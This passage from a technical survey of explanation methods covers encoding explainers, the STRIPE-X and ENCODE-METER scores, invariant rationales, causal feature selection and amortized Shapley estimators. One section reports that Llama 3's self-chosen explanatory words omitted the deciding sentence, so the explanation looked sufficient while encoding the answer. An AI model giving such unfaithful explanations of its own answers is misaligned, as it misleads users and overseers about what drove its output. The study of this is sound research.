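A score below $-H(Y)$ therefore indicates encoding. Strong detection is guaranteed only if $\alpha$ is large enough, and how large depends on the explainer. For two equally common labels, $I(X;Y)$ is at most 0.693 nats, so a weight of 20 detects every explainer with an ENCODE-METER above 0.035 nats. An explainer that encodes for only a few inputs can have a lower ENCODE-METER and go undetected.

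Puli and colleagues recommend choosing the explanation with the higher STRIPE-X score, but this can favor odd choices. An explainer that always shows an irrelevant feature scores −0.693 and ranks above one that shows the bit the output follows. A user who can see only one feature may well prefer the second explainer. STRIPE-X is easier to justify as a warning, to which a user could respond by allowing more features.

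### How the scores are estimated

With real data, neither part of STRIPE-X can be calculated exactly. Puli and colleagues rewrite ENCODE-METER as an average KL divergence between two predictions of the selection, one made with the label and one without it:

$$\phi(\mathcal{E})=\mathbb{E}_{(S,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\mid x_S=a}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(E_S\mid x_S=a,Y)\,\|\,P(E_S\mid x_S=a)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

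The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Train an EVAL-X evaluator to predict the label from different subsets of the features.
2. Run the explainer on the data and record which subset it selects for each input.
3. Train a second network on inputs that show only one of these subsets. It has to predict whether the explainer selected that subset, sometimes with the label as an extra input and sometimes with a placeholder instead.
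4. For each explanation, draw labels from the evaluator and compute how far each label shifts the second network's prediction.
5. Average these shifts, multiply by $\alpha$ and subtract the result from the EVAL-X score.

The second network must be retrained for every explainer. Puli and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this by using a generative model to fill in the hidden features. This version runs the explainer on the completed inputs and measures how strongly the selections depend on the label.

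### Tests on simulated data and images

The simulated data extended the three-bit example with two irrelevant features. One version used only bits, and the other used continuous numbers for every feature except $c$. ROAR gave an explainer that hid $c$ the same score as one that showed every feature. EVAL-X gave the explainer that hid $c$ a score of about −0.4, higher than the roughly −0.6 it gave an explainer that always showed $a$. STRIPE-X scored all three forms of encoding below −0.69 and the non-encoding explainer above that value.

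The image test used the task with the coloured patch and the two animals. Each image had four patches, two for the colour and two for the animals, and the explainers produced these scores on 10,000 test images:

| What the explainer shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that matters | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
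| One of two colour patches, depending on the label | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that matters, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

STRIPE-X was the only score that ranked both non-encoding explainers above all three encoding ones, but the table suggests a large estimation error. If the two colours and the two animals are equally common, the exact ENCODE-METER value for hiding the colour is 0.216 nats. The gap between −0.41 and −0.87, divided by $\alpha=20$, implies an estimate of only 0.023. With $\alpha=10$, the score would have been about −0.64, and STRIPE-X would have failed to detect this explainer's encoding.

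### REAL-X with only one feature

REAL-X, which trains its predictor on random masks, selected the control-flow feature for every input when it could choose how many features to show. Puli and colleagues then limited it to a single feature or image patch. On at least 80% of the simulated inputs and on every image, it made the same selection as the explainer that hides the control-flow feature. STRIPE-X correctly raised an alarm in both tests.

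Random masks stop the predictor from learning a code, but when the explainer can select only one feature, it still does best by using $c$ to choose that feature and then hiding $c$. Puli and colleagues found REAL-X's selections for the simulated data by comparing the possible subsets directly instead of training an explainer network, so the encoding came from the objective and the one-feature limit rather than from poor training.

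### Llama 3's choice of words

The definition applies to any method that selects part of an input, including a language model that explains its own answer. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 short reviews with two adjectives, such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." Each review ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. The ending is a control-flow feature because it determines which adjective describes the film.

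They asked Meta's language model Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and the words that explained it. For the review above, Llama 3 selected only "hollow" with the ordinary ending and only "resplendent" with the reversed one. In more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that described the film and left out the ending.

The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. Puli and colleagues emphasise that Llama 3 encoded even though it was told to include all the words it had looked at. But it was also told to use as few words as possible, and leaving out the ending is one way to do that. The experiment used only one model and one prompt, so it shows that such explanations can encode but not how often they do.

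### Limits of the measurements

The Llama 3 test covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the 10,000 reviews. With few distinct selections, the second network has many examples of each. Encoding would be much harder to measure in L2X's selections of ten words from a film review, because nearly every review has its own combination of word positions.

Errors in the evaluator can also make a useless explanation look perfect. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that wrongly predicts 1 when given only one particular noise feature, and 0 when given only another. An explainer that has the answer can select whichever noise feature produces it and get the best possible EVAL-X score. Hsia and colleagues exploited such errors in practice. With access to the evaluator, they could pick a single word from each review that made the evaluator output the classifier's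 label. The penalty in STRIPE-X could still expose this explainer, but only if the second network is accurate.

A large weight $\alpha$ magnifies small errors in ENCODE-METER and can cause an explainer that doesn't encode to be flagged, while with a small weight some encoding explainers go undetected. Puli and colleagues found that a weight of 20 separated the encoding and non-encoding explainers they had built, but that value may not suit other data.

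Other researchers have avoided estimating the amount of encoding. Oosterhuis and colleagues derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection not to leak information about the label or the hidden features, then built SUWR, a selection method that provably meets them. The 2026 tests by Ellinson and colleagues count how often a method selects the control-flow feature. These tests need no extra networks or penalty weight, but they require data whose control-flow feature is already known.

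## Whether the most informative features are the ones the model uses

An explanation can be free of encoding and still point to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a table has two columns, $u$ and $v$, that always hold the same fair bit. The black-box model reads $u$ and outputs its value with probability 0.9. It never reads $v$, so changing $v$ would never change the output. Each column provides 0.531 bits of information about the output, so with $k=1$ L2X's objective has the same value for both. An explainer that always shows $v$ doesn't encode, and the value of $v$ is enough to give the model's exact output probabilities.

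A column that the model does not use can even score higher than the columns it does use. Suppose a model outputs 1 exactly when two independent fair bits differ, and the table has a third column, unused by the model, that records whether they differ. With $k=1$, the third column provides 1 bit of information about the output and each of the others provides none on its own, so the objective selects the only column that has no effect on the output. Real tables often contain such columns, for example a total next to the figures it adds up.

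Models can also use features that carry no information by themselves. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) discusses suppressors, which help a model remove noise from other features. If one thermometer records the room temperature plus electrical interference, and a second records only the interference, a good model subtracts the second reading from the first. With $k=2$, L2X's objective favours both readings, because together they determine the temperature. With $k=1$, it leaves out the second reading, although the model uses both.

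### Keeping or breaking the correlations

$u$ and $v$ tie because the value-only prediction averages over real inputs, where the two columns always agree. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares this observational average with an interventional one, which draws the unknown features independently of the known ones. The choice of average also changes Shapley values. If $u$ and $v$ are both 1, the model gives an output of 1 a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average. Each column gets a Shapley value of 0.2 with the observational average, while $u$ gets 0.4 and $v$ gets 0 with the interventional one.

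The same thing happened with health records from 25,535 people. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it still received credit under observational Shapley values because it correlates with features the model did use. It received no credit under interventional Shapley values.

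Researchers disagree about which average is right. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that attributing an output to features requires the interventional average. Sarpong and Commey also cite work on risk management that takes the opposite position. Defenders of that position object that interventional averages test the model on combinations that never occur, such as $u=0$ with $v=1$, and can give implausibly large scores to strongly correlated features. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

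### Many equally good subsets

Liang and colleagues call the existence of several equally informative subsets the model identifiability problem. If a film review contains 20 mildly negative words and any ten of them are enough to determine the label, there are 184,756 equally good selections of ten. The objective scores them all the same, so the selection depends on accidents of training, such as the networks' starting weights. A reader who sees one selection learns that those ten words are enough, but can't conclude that the other ten matter less.

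Liang and colleagues expected their adversary, which penalises evidence left among the hidden features, to reduce this problem. It can distinguish between subsets that leave different amounts of evidence behind, but not between $u$ and $v$, because the adversary receives an identical copy of whichever column the explainer selects.

Some of the ambiguity comes from the models, because two equally accurate models may need different explanations. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that they vary almost in step. If a model relies more on one of two interchangeable features, there is another model with the same loss that relies more on the other. When two such features had equal effects, the order of their SHAP scores flipped 50.5% of the time, even with interventional SHAP. When their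 effects differed by 0.1, the order flipped 33.7% of the time with interventional SHAP and 47.9% with ordinary SHAP.

### An explainer that never consults the model

L2X can't always give different explanations for models that use different features. Its objective depends on the model only through its outputs on real inputs. A model that uses $v$ and ignores $u$ gives the same outputs on every real input as the model that uses $u$. Both models therefore have the same objective and the same set of best subsets, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

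L2X also has a practical risk, which Liang and colleagues call the sanity problem. After training, its explainer receives only the input, so its mask may reflect what is striking about the input and have little to do with the model. Liang and colleagues therefore also give their explainer the model's output. This ties the mask to the prediction but doesn't reveal how the model arrived at that prediction. The explainer still couldn't distinguish the model that reads $u$ from the one that reads $v$.

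Liang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews by randomising the model in one test and the data in another. The cosine similarity between the original masks and those produced after randomisation was 9.39% in the first test and 10.25% in the second. For masks of ten words, this means about one word stayed the same. They conclude that their explanations depend on the model. The result is necessary for that conclusion but doesn't prove it, because two explainers trained for the same model might also pick different words when many selections are equally good.

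A more direct test needs a model with features that are known to be irrelevant. The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) builds such tests from models that first select some features and then predict from those alone. It counts how often an explainer's top feature is irrelevant, and how often it ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. A correct explainer would never make either error. In *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019), LIME and SHAP did better than L2X most of the time, although the test was designed for feature-selection methods like L2X.

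Access to the model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation either. Clark and colleagues trained classifiers on 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training set, 80% of the dog photos and 20% of the cat photos had a watermark. Classifiers trained on this version relied on the watermark. Their AUROC was 0.92 on similar photos but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. In another version, the watermark was unrelated to the class, and in a third, none of the training photos had it.

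Five attribution methods, none of them L2X, marked the watermark as important in all three versions. More than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area was explained by whether the test photo had a watermark, and at most 3% by whether the watermark had been linked to the class in training. The scores resembled the output of a simple edge detector, so they mainly reflected how conspicuous the watermark was.

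### Explaining the data or explaining the model

As Jethani and colleagues note, instance-wise feature selection can explain either the data or a trained model, depending on whether $Y$ is the true label or the model's output. For example, a hospital's name might predict cancer in a set of radiology reports because one hospital treats the most serious cases. An explainer trained on true labels could correctly select the name, even if a classifier already in use had never received it as input.

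Selecting features by their mutual information with the model's output, instead of with the label, still doesn't fully explain the model. The correlations between features come from the data, so L2X can select the column $v$ even though the model doesn't use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the purpose, and they tested one case for each purpose. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants lowered their risk by changing up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change that setting the feature to its average would undo, though this is also the change an applicant wants to know about.

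The second case used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. The experimenters simulated a drug response from 40 randomly chosen genes, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a lasso model, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones, because they also assigned credit to relevant genes that the model had dropped. A biologist choosing genes for further tests may want to find these genes even though the model ignores them.

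### Words that predict in every environment

Researchers who extract rationales from text usually explain the data, and for them a correlated feature can be a mistake even if the predictor does use it. In beer reviews, praise of the taste predicts a good rating for smell. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, construct a small example in which mutual information can't identify the cause of the label $Y$:

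- $X_1$ is a fair bit, and $Y$ equals it with probability 0.9. It stands for the description of the smell.
- $X_2$ equals $Y$ with probability 0.9. It stands for the overall verdict, which the opinion of the smell influences.
- $X_3$ equals $X_1$ and $X_2$ when they agree, and is random otherwise. It stands for the description of the taste.

$X_1$ and $X_2$ each predict $Y$ correctly 90% of the time and provide 0.531 bits of information about it. Swapping them leaves the probability of every combination of values unchanged, so no criterion based only on these probabilities can be used to distinguish the cause from the effect.

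Chang and colleagues therefore use several environments, which are groups of data with different frequencies, such as reviews of different brands. Suppose that in a second environment $X_1$ is 1 in 60% of cases, and all the other rules stay the same:

| Feature | Correct when the feature is 1 | Correct when the feature is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 90% | 90% |
| $X_2$ | 92.6% | 86.7% |
| $X_3$ | 91.2% | 88.3% |

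Only the link between $X_1$ and the label is the same as before. With $E$ for the environment, the new objective is

$$\max\; I(X_S;Y)\quad\text{subject to } Y\perp E\mid X_S.$$

The condition means that someone who knows the selected words would learn nothing more about the label from the environment. To enforce it, Chang and colleagues train a second predictor that receives the environment as well as the selected words. If the second predictor does better than the ordinary one, the explainer is penalized.

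They tested this on film reviews to which they had added a comma or a full stop that matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. In the test data, the mark matched the label 10% or 30% of the time. Lei and colleagues' method selected the added mark in 78.2% of test reviews and predicted 72.3% of labels correctly. The invariant method never selected the mark and predicted 87.1% of labels correctly.

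The drop in accuracy shows that the first predictor relied on punctuation, so its selections accurately reflected how a bad model worked. Chang and colleagues accept that mutual information may describe a model's behaviour faithfully in such cases. Their method mainly improves the model, which in turn improves the explanation.

On beer reviews, they formed two environments according to how well a review's other ratings predicted the rating of interest. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human annotations when the explainer selected 20 words. The middle column is an earlier method with an adversary that predicts from the hidden words:

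| Aspect | Lei and colleagues' method | With an adversary | Invariant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 12.3 | 14.5 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 34.3 | 35.8 | 42.6 |
| Palate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 48.0 |

The methods' validation accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other for every aspect, so someone comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that one method was selecting the wrong sentences.

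Invariance works only if the environments differ in the right way. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, point out that forming them takes prior knowledge of the misleading features and leaves unknown ones untouched. They instead look at the words that remain after the selection. Removing praise of the taste hardly changes the prediction for appearance if the comments on appearance are still there, so misleading words count no more than noise. Their criterion selects the words whose removal changes the prediction most:

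$$\max_S\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid X_{\bar S})\bigr).$$

Here $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the unselected words. This criterion improved agreement with human annotations by up to 10.4% over recent alternatives. It assumes that misleading words share a hidden cause with the relevant ones, as when a good brand has both good taste and good looks. It doesn't cover words caused by the label, so it can't separate $X_1$ from $X_2$ in the example above.

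In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) still select features by mutual information but change the training data. They train an explainer, rewrite the sentences it selects to fit the opposite label, add the rewritten reviews to the training data, and repeat. Each round weakens the misleading correlations. The selections matched human annotations better than those of competing methods on all eight data sets. Their analysis requires a fairly good first explainer, because repetition strengthens the wrong correlation if the explainer selects the wrong sentences too often.

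### Diminishing returns from the second clue

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, object to selecting features by mutual information even when no feature is misleading. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", either half is enough to identify the sentiment, so adding the second half to the first increases mutual information only slightly. Suppose two clues each match the label with probability 0.9 and make their errors independently. The first provides 0.531 bits of information about the label, and the second adds only 0.211. The predictor's output also levels off as it becomes confident, which weakens the gradient further.

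To test this, Liu and colleagues took the words that annotators had marked in beer reviews, replaced some of them with random words from the same review, and gave the result to a trained predictor. Raising the share of marked words lowered the predictor's loss, but much more slowly once the share passed 60%.

Their alternative, N2R, uses the norm (the length) of the list of numbers by which the predictor's encoder represents the selected text. A trained network's weights respond strongly to only some directions in the space of inputs. Text with features that the network has learned tends to lie along these directions and produces a long vector, while unfamiliar text produces a short one. The predictor still minimises cross-entropy, but the explainer now minimises

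$$-\log\|\mathrm{Enc}(X_S)\|_2.$$

In the same test, the norm kept growing as the share of marked words rose, and grew faster near the end.

The main experiments used two sets of beer reviews and two of hotel reviews, with about 15% of each text selected. These are average F1 scores over five runs:

| Data set | Mutual information | A2I | N2R | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 66.5 | 67.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
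| Beer: aroma | 65.8 | 67.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel: service | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The "mutual information" column is Lei and colleagues' method, and A2I is the version with an attacker. N2R also raised the score from 36.4 to 40.2 on a set of artificial graphs. Another test used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the encoder and selected 10% of the text. N2R scored 49.9 for appearance, compared with 36.7 for the invariant method and 39.0 for the best competitor.

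Liu and colleagues also compared N2R with Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, Llama scored lower than N2R on both beer data sets (60.2 and 59.8), higher on hotel service (53.3) and about the same on cleanliness (39.9). The comparison favours N2R somewhat, because its selections were about as long as the annotations, whereas Llama's could be any length.

These results make a weaker case against mutual information than the paper's title suggests. The best scores came from combining mutual information with the norm. For beer aroma, the standard deviation of Lei and colleagues' method across runs was 10.4 points, far more than N2R's lead of 2.9. Liu and colleagues present N2R as finding the input that the network can use, but they score it against what people marked. Annotators mark every relevant phrase, so this test penalises a method that stops once it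 has enough evidence, which is not a failure if the goal is the shortest sufficient explanation.

### Measuring what happens when features are removed

In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) select the features with the greatest causal effect on the model's output. They measure causal strength as in *Quantifying causal influences*, by Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012). The measure compares the original distribution with the one that would result if the link between some features and the output were cut and the output received random values of those features instead. The strength of the link is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

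If the features are independent, this measure reduces to conditional mutual information, $I(X_S;Y\mid X_{\bar S})$, which is the information the selected features add about $Y$ for someone who already knows all the others. Panda and colleagues divide images into patches and assume that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. This assumption is false for handwritten digits, because a stroke runs from one patch into the next.

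The two identical columns show what the assumption hides. All figures are in bits:

| Measure | $u$, which the model reads | $v$, the unused copy |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the output | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Conditional mutual information, given the other column | 0 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 0.531 | 0 |

Only causal strength identifies the column that the model uses. Janzing and colleagues warn that conditional mutual information is zero for a copied variable, however strong its influence. The criterion in Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper has the same limitation, because for any fixed subset its average over inputs equals the conditional mutual information. Both measures also give low scores to repeated evidence in a text. For example, if a review has 20 negative words and any ten suffice, removing ten changes nothing.

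In practice, the method Panda and colleagues use is closer to the original idea than their formula is. They blank the selected patches, run the black-box model on the rest, and train the explainer to make the model's original output as unlikely as possible. In the example, blanking $u$ would change the output for half the inputs and blanking $v$ never would, so the method would find the correct column. However, it relies on the model's outputs for unfamiliar, partly blank inputs, and it needs the model's gradients, which L2X does not need.

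They compared their method with L2X on three pairs of image classes. The last two columns show how much more probability the model gives its prediction when it receives the selected parts than when it receives the same number of random ones:

| Images | Parts shown | Post-hoc accuracy, causal method | Post-hoc accuracy, L2X | Gain over random, causal method | Gain over random, L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
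| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 patches | 95.3% | 94.2% | 0.351 | 0.318 |
| T-shirts and shoes | 4 patches | 91.0% | 88.5% | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60.0% | 51.0% | 0.078 | −0.017 |

The causal method's lead over L2X is small on digits, and with six patches L2X did slightly better on clothing (96.3% against 95.6%). On birds and trucks, the causal method led by 12 percentage points with 40% of the pixels. Panda and colleagues call the gain over random parts an average causal effect, but like post-hoc accuracy, it measures whether the selected parts are enough for the model to make its prediction when everything else is blank. Their explainer, unlike L2X's, was trained on the model's responses to blanked images, which may account for some of the difference.

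### When predictiveness is the right test

These objections matter little to a user who wants a short summary of the evidence. Suppose a doctor receives a risk score based on hundreds of measurements and asks for the three that best support it. If two laboratory values always rise and fall together, either will do, whichever one the model uses. The doctor needs to know whether the three values justify the score, and the value-only prediction shows this. If the explanation doesn't encode, Puli and colleagues' result guarantees that its values support the prediction as well as they appear to.

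*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) argues that when rationale extraction is used to explain data, it should find the features that are predictive in the training data, whether or not people would have chosen them. If a hospital's name predicts a cancer diagnosis, a method that selects the name has found something true about the data, but a comparison with human annotations would wrongly count it as an error. Such a method could also find patterns that nobody has noticed before.

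Crediting a feature the model doesn't use can still be useful. A lender may exclude a protected characteristic from its model and still make decisions that correlate with it through other features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues note that observational scores can reveal this, whereas interventional scores for the excluded feature are zero by construction.

The defence fails when the user plans to change something. An applicant who improves a figure that the model ignores will still not get the loan, and a developer who deletes an unused copy of a patient ID will not have fixed the model. The defence also fails when the correlations change, as they did for the film reviews with added punctuation. In these cases the user needs to know how the model responds to altered inputs, which mutual information measured on the original data can't show.

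## What is lost when one network explains every input

LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model many times to explain each input, while a trained explainer relies on what it has learned from other inputs. This saves computation only if the explainer handles enough inputs to offset the computation used to train it. It can also produce a bad explanation even when its training objective is sound.

The loss from using one network for every input is easiest to measure for Shapley values, because each input has one correct set of scores. With L2X, several subsets of features may be equally informative, so two explainers can select different features for the same input and both be correct.

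### Networks that output Shapley values

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output Shapley values without ever computing correct ones for it to copy. (Three of them also developed REAL-X.) For an input $x$, let $v_x(z)$ be the model's output for one class when only the features shown by the mask $z$ are known. The network's scores $\phi(x)$ should minimise

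$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(z)-v_x(0)-z^{\top}\phi(x)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

where $z^{\top}\phi(x)$ is the sum of the scores of the visible features. This is Kernel SHAP's regression, averaged over all inputs instead of solved for each one.

The feature scores must also add up to the change in output from no features to all of them. In Lundberg and Lee's example, a sickness score is 0 with neither fever nor cough, 5 with only one of them, and 2 with both. Without the constraint, the loss would push both feature scores to 5, because with two features every mask in the regression shows exactly one. When the scores must add up to 2, the best choice is the correct one, 1 each. FastSHAP can enforce the sum by subtracting any excess equally from the scores. If the network outputs 2 and 1, they become 1.5 and 0.5. Jethani and colleagues prove that this correction brings the scores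 closer to the true values.

FastSHAP usually gets $v_x(z)$ from a surrogate, a second network that learns to match the model's output from randomly masked inputs. Like REAL-X's predictor, the surrogate never trains on masks that an explainer chose, so it can't learn to infer the model's output from the explainer's choice of features. FastSHAP's objective does not involve mutual information.

On three tabular datasets, Kernel SHAP needed between 1,200 and 2,000 model evaluations per input to match the accuracy FastSHAP reached in one forward pass. The most efficient sampling method needed 200 to 500. With more evaluations than that, sampling becomes more accurate than FastSHAP, which cannot use extra evaluations to improve its estimate.

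Exact Shapley values take too much computation for images, so Jethani and colleagues measured how well a separate network could recover the model's label as they added or removed the highest-scoring regions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, Kernel SHAP with the same surrogate did better than FastSHAP when regions were added (0.86 against 0.78, where higher is better) but worse when they were removed (0.54 against 0.42, where lower is better). Learning from many inputs can average out the noise in individual estimates, so a trained explainer may improve on a slow method that uses too few samples.

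That noise is severe for text. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, ran Kernel SHAP repeatedly on the same restaurant reviews, with 200 samples per review. The word rankings from two runs had an average correlation of only 0.16 and shared about one of their top five words.

Yang and colleagues therefore computed more reliable scores for a training set. Their reference method adds the words of a text one at a time in random order, records how much each addition changes the classifier's output, and averages over 25 orders. A network based on BERT then learned to copy these scores by minimising the squared error. Again, there is no mutual information in the objective. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference scores on restaurant reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the classifier judges whether one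 sentence follows from the other:

| Method | Seconds per review | Reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | under 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 3.47 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 33.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 123.29 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reference method, run again | 183.72 | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The network did better on reviews than a method using 2,000 samples, but much worse on sentence pairs. When Yang and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words, the classifier's accuracy fell faster with the network's ranking than with the ranking from 200 samples, but more slowly than with the ranking from 2,000.

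Squared error is also a doubtful target if users care about how the words rank in importance. The squared difference between two runs of Kernel SHAP with 25 samples rounded to zero, yet the correlation between their rankings was 0.04. Yang and colleagues suggest a loss based on ranking as future work.

### When training pays for itself

If training takes time $T$, a slow method takes $c_{\text{slow}}$ per explanation and the trained explainer takes $c_{\text{fast}}$, the two have used equal time after

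$$N=\frac{T}{c_{\text{slow}}-c_{\text{fast}}}$$

explanations. FastSHAP trained for 694 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 146 minutes on Imagenette, a smaller set of larger photos. It then explained 1,000 images in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 1,090 on Imagenette. The measured times give these approximate break-even points:

| FastSHAP compared with | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
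|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 1,530 images | 134 images |
| Kernel SHAP with a surrogate | 720 images | 125 images |
| DeepSHAP | 130,000 images | 25,000 images |
| GradCAM | 2 million images | 560,000 images |

(The second row includes the surrogate's training time for both methods.) GradCAM and DeepSHAP work only on neural networks whose internals are accessible. For someone with that access, speed is a poor reason to train FastSHAP. Imagenette has only 13,394 images, so training FastSHAP and using it to explain them all would take longer than explaining them with either GradCAM or DeepSHAP.

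Training takes longer when it requires precomputed scores. Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 reviews were enough for good performance. Computing the reference scores for these reviews, at 183.72 seconds each, takes 255 hours on one graphics processor, before the network's own training. The network then saves time overall only after explaining at least 27,500 reviews, compared with Kernel SHAP at 2,000 samples, or at least 269,000, compared with Kernel SHAP at 200 samples. The second comparison is less meaningful because 200 samples give much worse rankings.

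Training costs also differ between explainers, and Hide&Seek took far less time than INVASE on the same artificial data.

The explainer must be trained again whenever the black-box model changes. A company that retrains its review classifier every week would need to explain 27,500 reviews a week for this to take no more computation than using 2,000 samples per review. Keeping the old explainer would avoid the retraining, but an explainer like L2X's receives only the input, so it would still explain the previous classifier.

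### Errors on individual inputs

In their theorem, Chen and colleagues choose the best subset for each input separately, but L2X uses one network, with one set of parameters, for all inputs. They note that L2X can reach the optimum only if the family of possible explainers is large enough.

A variant of the three-bit example shows what is lost when the explainer is too simple to choose the right bit for every input. The variant has two control bits, $c$ and $e$. The output follows $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ and $e$ differ, and follows $b$ with probability 0.9 if they are equal. Always showing the bit that the output follows gives a value-only code length of 0.637 bits. An explainer that chooses between $a$ and $b$ by comparing a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold can choose correctly for at most three of the four combinations of $c$ and $e$, so its average code length is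 at least 0.759 bits. More training data would not help, but a separate search for each input could find the right bit every time.

A larger network can represent more rules, but it can also overfit. For this reason, Chen and colleagues suggest restricting the explainer when the value-only prediction is hard to estimate.

Inputs unlike the training data cause further errors. Yang and colleagues applied a classifier and an explainer, both trained on restaurant reviews, to film reviews. The explainer's correlation with the reference scores fell from 0.61 on restaurant reviews to about 0.50. Its lead over sampling shrank much more, because Kernel SHAP reached only 0.24 with 200 samples on restaurant reviews but 0.46 with 100 samples on film reviews. The explainer was still over 90 times faster. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on such explanations without checking them.

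A trained explainer doesn't indicate which of its outputs need checking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues give the example of a pizza review that a classifier labelled negative. The customer calls the pizza "not amazing on the cheese", but the trained explainer missed "not amazing" and wrongly marked "Better than", from the phrase "Better than most chain pizza". Its squared error was 0.31.

Their method estimates the explainer's reliability on each input in one of two ways. The first trains several explainers with different random seeds and measures how much their scores vary. The second trains another network to predict the explainer's error. The user decides what share of inputs should keep the fast explanation. The least certain inputs get a weighted average of the fast scores and newly sampled ones,

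$$\lambda\,\phi_{\text{fast}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_{\text{sampled}}(x),$$

with $\lambda$ fitted on held-out data to minimise the error. For the pizza review, this reduced the squared error to 0.07.

Disagreement between explainers is an imperfect sign of error. Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistake, and training several of them multiplies the compute needed for training. For L2X, explainers could also disagree because several subsets of features are equally good.

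Yang and colleagues measured how much sampling improves when it starts from the network's scores. On restaurant reviews, the network's scores alone had a correlation of 0.61, which rose to 0.71 after sampling five random word orders. Sampling the same five orders without the network reached 0.69. Five orders take about 37 seconds per review, judging by the time for 25, so a user who can wait that long hardly needs the network.

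### Optimising a mask for one input

MaRC, the method of Brinner and Zarrieß, trains no explainer. For each input, it adjusts a soft mask $z$ by gradient descent on

$$\min_z\;-\log P_m(y\mid x_{\text{kept}})+\log P_m(y\mid x_{\text{rest}})+\Omega(z).$$

Here $x_{\text{kept}}$ is the input with the masked-out words blended into padding, and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the input with the kept words blended into padding instead. The first term rewards a mask that keeps enough evidence for the label $y$, and the second rewards one that leaves none in the other words. $\Omega$ penalises large masks and favours connected passages. Each word's weight also spreads to its neighbours over a distance that the optimisation adjusts. A mask that keeps "good" is therefore likely to keep a preceding "not" as well.

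This search can't inherit errors from other inputs, and it works immediately on a new version of the model. But every step needs forward and backward passes through the model, so the search requires access to gradients, whereas L2X does not. An unconstrained search can also exploit the model's quirks. Brinner and Zarrieß cite experiments in which networks confidently classified images that looked like random noise. The smooth masks are partly a defence against this, as is the random noise that MaRC adds to text at every step.

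MaRC achieved the best results to date on a task of extracting whole paragraphs as rationales, without a specially trained model. A separate search for each input can therefore compete with trained extractors. But the methods also have different objectives, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of amortisation.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same random deletions from a document can train either a separate explanation for each answer or one explainer for all of them. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) studies how to find the parts of a document that influenced a model's answer. The slow approach, which resembles LIME, fits a new linear model for each answer to predict how likely that answer remains after the deletions.

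Their faster method, AT2, uses attention heads, the components of a language model that assign weights to earlier words whenever it produces a new one. Some heads concentrate on the relevant passage and others on seemingly unrelated words. AT2 learns one coefficient $\theta_h$ per head and scores a part $s$ of the document by

$$\tau(s)=\sum_h \theta_h\,\mathrm{Attn}_h(s),$$

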